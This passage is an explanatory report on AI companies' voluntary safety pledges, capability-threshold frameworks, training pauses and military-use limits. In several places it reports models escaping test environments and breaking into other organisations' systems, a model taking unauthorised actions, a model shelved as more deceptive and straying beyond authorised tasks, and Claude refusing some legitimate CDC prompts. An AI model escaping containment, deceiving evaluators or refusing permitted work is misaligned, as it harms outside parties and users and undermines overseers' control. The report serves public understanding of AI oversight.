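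Companies have also disagreed with critics about whether they kept the rest of the pledge. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking it. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but published a report on its safety testing only about three weeks later. The parliamentarians also complained that the company had not been clear about the role of outside testers, such as government agencies. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The commitments set up no body to rule on such complaints.

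Outsiders can see when a transparency report is late, but it is much harder for them to check the central promise of the Seoul pledge, to hold back a model that is too dangerous. They may never learn of a model that a company quietly abandons. If the company releases a model, the main evidence that it stayed below the danger threshold is usually the company's own assessment. Counting published frameworks therefore cannot show whether this promise has ever constrained a signatory.

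### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The next big joint pledge came after AI models had broken into outside systems during tests. In early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met US officials and agreed to a new voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the companies are keeping their promises.

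Trump signed the Accord with six executives on 29 September and posted it publicly on Truth Social. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" here means AI of any kind, which is how Trump has told federal agencies to use the term. Some coverage calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

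The companies largely wrote Trump's AI industry pledge themselves. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported that it began with Zuckerberg. He had talked with the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for the Chinese president a week earlier, then circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests, and administration officials helped shape the text. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, notes that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

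The signatories agreed that companies which train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
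3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole system. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Suppose a model under test reaches the internet and breaks into another company's server. The first layer should detect this and stop it. If that layer fails, the internal team should find out why and have it fixed. The outside auditor should notice if the team has been too lenient, and the board committee should hear about all of this without relying on executives who might prefer to release the model on time. This independent reporting to the board is the Accord's best idea, because it addresses the kind of failure The New York Times described at OpenAI.

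The 2023 commitments already included outside red-teaming of models. The Accord's auditor is meant to test the company's controls instead, which is closer to what a financial auditor does with a firm's accounts.

Most of the Accord deals with procedure. It names no capability that a company must not build and no result that would oblige it to stop. The closest it comes to a red line is the sentence about hacking, which concerns a model's behaviour and sounds absolute, but the companies agreed no consequence for breaking it. When they signed, three of the six had already reported models going beyond their test environments. Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation.

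### Penalties and the first deadlines

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Its text states that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The signatories and the president's advisers seem to have disagreed about how much it settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

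Any punishment would have to come from existing law. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, as Duball points out, though it can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise may in some cases be deception. Private parties can also sue. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the break-in at Hugging Face, but the claim rests on a computer fraud statute and does not depend on any pledge.

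The administration did create a group to follow up. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead a "Super Intelligence Force". By mid-October, the group had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

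The September text had no dates. After a meeting with the task force in early December, the six companies accepted some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out from a White House statement:

| Step each company agreed to take | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
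| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

This is an improvement on 2023, because journalists can ask on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor. But meeting the deadlines shows only that a company has made appointments and announcements. A company can meet all three December deadlines before its auditor has examined any model, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies promised only to "aim" to hold the board meeting. The minimum standards due in January are internal, so they could differ between companies as much as the Seoul thresholds do. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which might narrow the differences,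 but there is no deadline for that work.

LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the deadlines as binding but also notes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. A deadline makes a pledge easier to check, but without a consequence for missing it, the pledge is still voluntary.

An auditor inside the company could see much of what Wang and colleagues could not, such as whether staff can copy the model weights or whether managers overrule the safety team. But the company chooses the auditor, the findings go to its own board, and none of the four layers includes publishing them. Unless the companies or the task force decide to publish the findings, the public may learn in 2027 that every signatory has an auditor but not what any auditor found.

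### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the Accord, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Six countries also signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Research groups including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation, supported it.

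The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Several of the ten companies that did sign are not competing to build the most capable general models. Black Forest Labs, for example, is known for image generation and Synthesia for video. Counting the signatories therefore overstates how much of the frontier the Paris Call covers.

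The companies promised outside testing and mechanisms for shutting down their systems. Macron described three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the risks of the most advanced models, better sharing of warnings after a serious incident, and more responsibility for developers. If outside evaluators published their results, people could compare them with what a company said about its model, but neither the 2023 commitments nor the Accord provides for such publication.

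The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), one of the organisers of the Global Call, objected that the declaration was too weak, Stanciuc reports. The signatories had agreed no shared limits on risk. The criticism seems fair, because a shutdown mechanism is useful only if somebody decides to use it, and without a common threshold each company decides for itself when a model has become too dangerous to keep running. Likewise, if an outside evaluator found that a model could plan a serious cyberattack, the developer could acknowledge the finding, publish it and carry on without breaking its pledge.

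The Paris Call is weaker in this respect than the Seoul commitments, in which each company at least promised to choose a threshold and stop there. In its favor, the Paris text adds things Seoul lacked, above all the sharing of warnings between companies and governments, and governments signed it alongside the companies. A signatory state can press a signatory company, though signing gives neither any legal power to press the other.

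### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent pledge is also the loosest. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders, including Huang and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles with the participants in confidential talks and published them on 4 December.

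It isn't clear that any company signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, says the document has no list of signatories. The publisher's announcement, Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), supports Faisal's account. It refers to participants who "contributed to the development" of the principles and doesn't mention signatures. In the same announcement, George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, welcomes the principles on the company's behalf. It is safest to say that the companies helped write the text and have publicly approved of it, which commits them to less than a signature would.

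Hardly anyone in the industry would dispute most of the principles. They include the claims that AI is an engine of human progress and that it should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Others are that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and that it should widen access to education and fulfilling work. Two principles come closer to red lines. One is that prudence at the frontier is common sense, and the other is that human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate". The second could be read as covering nuclear weapons, but neither principle forbids a particular act or capability.

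No organization checks whether companies follow the principles, and companies face no penalty if they do not. Ditchley says it wanted to describe values and limits against which people could judge their choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation. Stuart Russell welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies cannot go on acting as if the decisions were theirs alone, citing recent cyberattacks and warnings that AI could undermine encryption.

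Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) makes the best case for the text, which is that critics can later quote it back at the companies. This would work better for some parts than others. One of the practical implications listed with the principles is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. A journalist could check whether a particular hospital or court offers such an appeal. But the hospital or court would usually be the one providing it, so the companies that helped write the principle could blame their customer if there was none.

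## Company safety frameworks: when a developer says it will stop

The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul are the closest thing they have to their own red lines, because a framework can commit a company to withhold a model it would like to sell. It is less clear now than in 2023 how firmly the frameworks commit companies to do this.

### How an if-then commitment works

A framework consists mainly of if-then commitments: if a model turns out to be able to do something dangerous, the company will take certain steps before going further. This avoids an argument about how soon the danger will arrive. A researcher who expects AI to help with biological weapons next year can accept the same rule as a manager who thinks it never will, since the manager expects that the company will never have to act on the rule.

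A company that follows such a rule goes through six steps:

1. It names a danger, such as a small group using a model to make a pathogen.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger would become serious.
3. It tests the model, for example by comparing how well people plan laboratory work with and without its help.
4. If the model has reached the threshold, or may have, the company applies safeguards. Some stop users from drawing on the dangerous ability, and others stop thieves from copying the model.
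5. It judges how much risk remains with the safeguards in place.
6. It proceeds if it finds that risk acceptable, and otherwise holds the model back.

Testing is technically the weakest step. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a poor result may only mean that the testers failed to draw it out. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also warns that models now recognise tests more often. If testers miss a dangerous ability as a result, the company never applies the safeguards, however strict its promise.

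Companies have the most discretion when they judge the remaining risk. The industry has no agreed measure of how much risk is acceptable, so two companies with the same test results and safeguards can reach opposite decisions.

### Biological weapons in Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background.

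The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only a few hundred. Anthropic compares each model with a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. If it compared each model only with the previous one, its models could cross the threshold through a series of small improvements, none of which looked significant.

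In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on predefined tests, saying they might miss new risks or be too conservative. It now has to argue its case from whatever evidence it has, and it publishes the argument in a Risk Report every three to six months. It adds an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already covered.

At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a set of protections it calls ASL-3. These protections include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls. At the higher threshold, it promises protections at least as strong for a wider range of uses.

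The policy also sets out what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. At the higher threshold, these recommendations are much stricter than Anthropic's own promises. Even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the model. That would probably require security close to SL4, which the research organisation RAND defines as enough to resist most operations by the leading cyber powers. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard on its own.

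Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, judge the remaining risk and decide whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust is a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board.

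The policy does not explicitly oblige Anthropic to halt when a model crosses either weapons threshold. Its promise to maintain the protections implies that it would not release a model without them, but the only explicit duties to delay apply to models that can automate AI research. In other cases Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing.

### Six frameworks compared

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the elements company frameworks share, but the conditions vary widely.

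OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest rule, with two levels. OpenAI may not release a model with High capability until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model has Critical capability, meaning that it could open up "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm", OpenAI must have adequate safeguards while still developing it. In biology, High capability means roughly the same as Anthropic's lower threshold, so the two companies might describe the same model in similar terms, but only OpenAI has an explicit rule against releasing it without sufficient safeguards.

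The entries below for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI describe their 2025 texts, some of which the companies have since revised.

| Company | What can trigger a halt | Training or release | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that can automate AI research, in two situations | Both | Determines whether the duty to delay applies |
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability without adequate safeguards | Release at High, development at Critical | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions |
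| Google DeepMind | A dangerous capability that available safeguards cannot handle | Either, at the company's discretion | The company may not adopt some measures unless others do |
| Meta | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe | Release at high risk, development at critical risk | Rivals' models affect whether Meta's is "unique" |
| Microsoft | A risk it cannot sufficiently reduce | Both | No explicit clause |
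| xAI | Failing set tests of the model's behaviour | Release | No explicit clause |

xAI's thresholds are the most precise. For example, a model must answer fewer than one in twenty requests for restricted information. This makes the rule easy to check, but it measures what the model does rather than what it is able to do. A model that could design a pathogen passes as long as it nearly always refuses, which offers little protection if somebody steals the model and removes the refusals. Precision also does not make a threshold strict. Another xAI test measures whether models lie under pressure, and a model could lie in 49 percent of cases and still pass.

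Each company makes the decision internally. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates decide, and at Google DeepMind, corporate governance bodies do.

The companies can also amend their own frameworks. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. Outsiders can then see if a promise has been weakened, but they have no power to block the change.

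Anthropic lets outsiders check some of its conduct. About once a year, it commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, though the reviewer does not assess whether the resulting decisions were safe. It must also obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. If only one of those conditions holds, the review is optional unless the trust asks for one.

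### What happens when a rival goes ahead

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. OpenAI added one in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has gone ahead without comparable safeguards and publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its own. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

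The word "uniquely" in Meta's 2025 framework had a similar effect. If another company's model already made an attack possible, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it, and Meta could argue that it had not reached the critical threshold. That threshold would become harder to reach as other companies released dangerous models.

Anthropic has reversed the usual arrangement. Its earlier policies required a pause by default, but reserved the option of lowering safeguards if a less careful rival was about to pass the same threshold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic continues by default, and its rivals' conduct determines when it has to stop. It must delay in two situations, both of which involve a model that can automate AI research:

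- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for its safety. It must then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good.

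If Anthropic builds such a model while one careful rival and one careless rival are each two months behind, it has no duty to delay, because it has no significant lead and cannot show that all its competitors are safe. Situations like this may well be normal. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes a November 2026 passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It would still have to publish its reasoning, and the board would have to approve the report if the reasoning relied heavily on rivals' conduct.

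### How the stopping rules changed

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed at the time to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic has since revised the framework eight times.

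Some revisions strengthened the policy. In April 2026, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Other revisions removed or narrowed commitments, including one on self-replication, the usual example of a behaviour red line. Under the 2023 policy, a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own would have triggered stricter safeguards automatically. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a "checkpoint" that only prompted more testing, because it had concluded that the level of ability it first chose did not justify the stricter safeguards. Version 3.4 has no separate threshold for self-replication.

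In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied the ASL-3 protections for the first time. Anthropic said the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not affect it much. That may be right, but a company can loosen its own rule this way just before the rule first applies.

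The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) described the rewrite as a response to what it had learned from using the policy for more than two years. Its main stated reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer carry out research on making it safe. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

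Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had written in the policy log that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) had determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold, but added that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The old rule was therefore close to applying when Anthropic replaced it, though the timing does not show that this difficulty caused the rewrite.

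The remaining duties to delay depend on how Anthropic defines automated AI research. A model meets the current definition if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI progress had doubled in speed, automation was a plausible cause, and the trend seemed likely to speed progress further.

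Doubling means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so developers would have to make about an 81-fold gain in a single year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI was speeding up research dramatically but other factors were slowing it down by as much. A company could therefore rely heavily on AI to do its research without meeting this part of the definition.

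OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, barred the release of any model above "medium" risk. The 2025 version allows the release of models with High capability if they have adequate safeguards. The retreat is smaller than it sounds because the 2023 rule scored a model's risk after safeguards, while the 2025 levels describe what the model can do without them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new text as setting stronger requirements for reducing risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon after, agreed that the new structure was more sensible. But it objected that the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

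Google DeepMind made a less noticeable change. Under its 2024 framework, the company would put work on hold or take other precautions if a model neared a threshold before safeguards were ready. In the 2025 version, the company says only that its response may include a hold.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, also grades companies on safety. For its July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers relied mostly on public policies, research and company disclosures, and on a survey that five of the companies completed.

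Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to Axios, the reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for "moving the goalposts" by diluting or dropping their promises to stop work on a model that came close to a danger threshold.

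The grades are partly a matter of opinion. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. The three companies that failed were among the four that did not answer the survey, so missing information may explain some of their low marks. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights, since their customers can add whatever controls they need.

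The finding about pauses is more solid because readers can compare the old and new texts. It clearly holds for Anthropic, which replaced an unconditional promise to pause with a conditional one. The case against OpenAI is weaker because its current framework still requires safeguards for a Critical model during development. The competitor clause is the main way that framework has become less strict.

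### When companies held back

Despite the weaker texts, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work at least five times between July and November 2026.

| Company and date | What it held back | Main reason given or reported | Did its framework require this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face break-in, and a model near the Critical cyber threshold | In part |
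| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models for several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its models during tests | Apparently not |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model's escape from its test environment | Apparently not |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Unclear |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks | A decision to set a higher safety standard | Apparently not |

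OpenAI's first pause comes closest to a framework working as designed. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones.

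Meanwhile, on 7 August, OpenAI decided to act on preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capability. Astra work that met the strictest security requirements could continue, but a significant number of other jobs remained paused until they met those requirements. This is roughly what the framework requires at the Critical level. However, the framework has no comparable trigger for a break-in, and OpenAI did not specify how much of the slowdown each event caused. On 20 August, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quoted OpenAI's safety lead Mia Glaese as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

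OpenAI also introduced an if-then rule for individual experiments. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The rule is much narrower than a capability threshold, but staff can apply it without first agreeing on how dangerous the model is.

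The company announced in the same post that it would revise its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the revision to Astra nearing the critical threshold. Rewriting a rule just as a model reaches its threshold invites suspicion, though OpenAI said it wanted its safeguards to cover training as well as release. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Training would then stop unless the developer could justify it, whereas under a capability threshold it continues until somebody detects a danger. OpenAI was still drafting the framework that would make this a rule.

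By then OpenAI had stopped again. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), summarising a report by The Verge, says the halt began on 20 September, after a model escaped its isolated test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI later confirmed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company then set its strongest models to attack its defences, and they escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which also describes how training resumed. This pause was caused by a containment failure, not by a test result that crossed a threshold.

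OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters relayed reports that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyber-offence and AI self-improvement, so its thresholds do not obviously cover these problems. Mowshowitz had criticised the framework for applying only to specific, named and measurable dangers (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, 2025).

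OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk levels for loss of control, but the reports do not attribute the decision to it. Either way, OpenAI held back a finished product for reasons its main framework does not list. The delay was fairly short, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Anthropic paused some AI training in the summer after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber-offence.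 For misaligned models in high-stakes settings, the company plans to report on the risk and its monitoring. The pause therefore seems to have gone beyond what the policy required.

Amodei announced Anthropic's second delay on 30 November, eleven days after the company's stock market debut. The company postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. Amodei described it as proactive, which suggests that the policy did not require it. He considers a six-week delay very substantial in such a close race. He rejects a general pause, but writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could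 build AI safely.

These cases are good evidence that managers will sometimes accept delays for safety, but weak evidence that their frameworks compel them to. A later chief executive, or the same one under more commercial pressure, could decide the other way without breaking a written promise. Outsiders know about the pauses mainly from the companies, and cannot easily check what stopped or for how long.

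### A company's threshold and a universal prohibition

A developer that reaches a capability threshold can usually continue once it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI, for example, can sell a model with High biological capability if it judges that its filters work. An absolute ban on models with that capability would still apply after the developer improved its filters. Governments could instead prohibit any developer from releasing such a model without specified safeguards. This rule would differ from a company framework mainly in who sets the standard and who decides whether a model meets it.

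*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability to AI governance. Under this account, an organisation is accountable only if outsiders can observe what it does and a competent body can demand reasons and impose consequences. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly meet the first requirement, and outside reviewers can publish their disagreements. But under the policy, nobody outside the company can order it to stop. Laws that make parts of these frameworks enforceable change this to some extent.

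A company can act on thresholds it sets itself much faster than governments can amend a treaty. OpenAI, for example, extended its monitoring to all Astra work involving tools once it decided that the model might be Critical. A company can also write rules for dangers that legislators have not yet considered. However, it can loosen its rules just as quickly, and they do not bind its competitors.

Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. In its policy, it concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which frontier developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough.

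## Company limits on military and surveillance use

AI companies were arguing about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance long before they adopted capability thresholds. A developer that limits these uses relies heavily on its customers to comply.

### What the founders asked for in 2017

In August 2017 the founders of more than a hundred robotics and AI companies wrote to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or needlessly cruel effects. Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman were among those who signed the letter. IEEE Spectrum, which reprinted it, counted 116 founders from 26 countries.

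In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), company founders welcome a new UN expert group on autonomous weapons and offer it technical advice. They ask governments to prevent an arms race in these weapons, protect civilians from their misuse and avoid their destabilising effects. They end by pleading for a way to protect everyone from these dangers. The letter does not call for a ban, though people often remember it that way. That demand came from the accompanying press release, as Fortune (2017) noted at the time.

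A founder who preferred ordinary regulation could have signed the letter in good conscience. The founders also made no promises about their own products. Before the letter, Canada's Clearpath Robotics was the only company that had formally called for a ban, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Google's weapons pledge

After an outcry over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google decided in 2018 not to renew the contract. It also promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems (EPIC, *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025).

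The pledge's wording left some room for interpretation. According to Data Center Dynamics, it covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms". The principal purpose of a program that identifies vehicles in drone video is arguably image analysis, even if an officer uses the results to choose a target. Governments also disagree widely about which surveillance is acceptable.

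On 4 February 2025, Google deleted its promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, weeks after its chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that "democracies should lead in AI development". That is a reason for a company to work with democratic armed forces, but it doesn't explain why the company should stop ruling out particular uses.

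Google dropped the pledge after more than six years, and it needed nobody's consent to do so. In September 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported on records that The Intercept had sued to obtain. The records document close ties between the US military and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

### How a limit works in a contract

One advantage of a contract term over a published principle is that a second party has agreed to it. Typically the developer writes a usage policy that customers must accept to get access. If a customer breaks the policy, the developer can cut off the service or sue.

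To do either, the developer has to find out about the breach. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity as it happens, and requires users to accept a usage policy.

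Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a much weaker middle layer. A monitor scores prompts for risk but cannot intervene, and Anthropic sees neither the scores nor the prompts. The order calls the usage policy for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

If an analyst used Claude Gov to compile files on thousands of American protesters, that could breach Anthropic's policy, but the company would probably learn of it only through a leak, a contractor or the Pentagon itself.

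A developer could instead train the model to refuse prohibited requests, which works even when nobody is monitoring how the model is used. But refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

A government also has powers that other customers lack. It can refuse to buy from anyone who sets conditions, shut a supplier out of public contracts, or use emergency law to compel a company to serve it. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used or threatened all three against Anthropic.

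### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024 when the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

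Both limits are narrower than the red lines that campaigners want. The surveillance limit protects only Americans, while the Global Call's example covers everyone. Anthropic justified the weapons limit by arguing that Claude could not yet do the job reliably. A more reliable model would weaken that argument, but a red line would still apply.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

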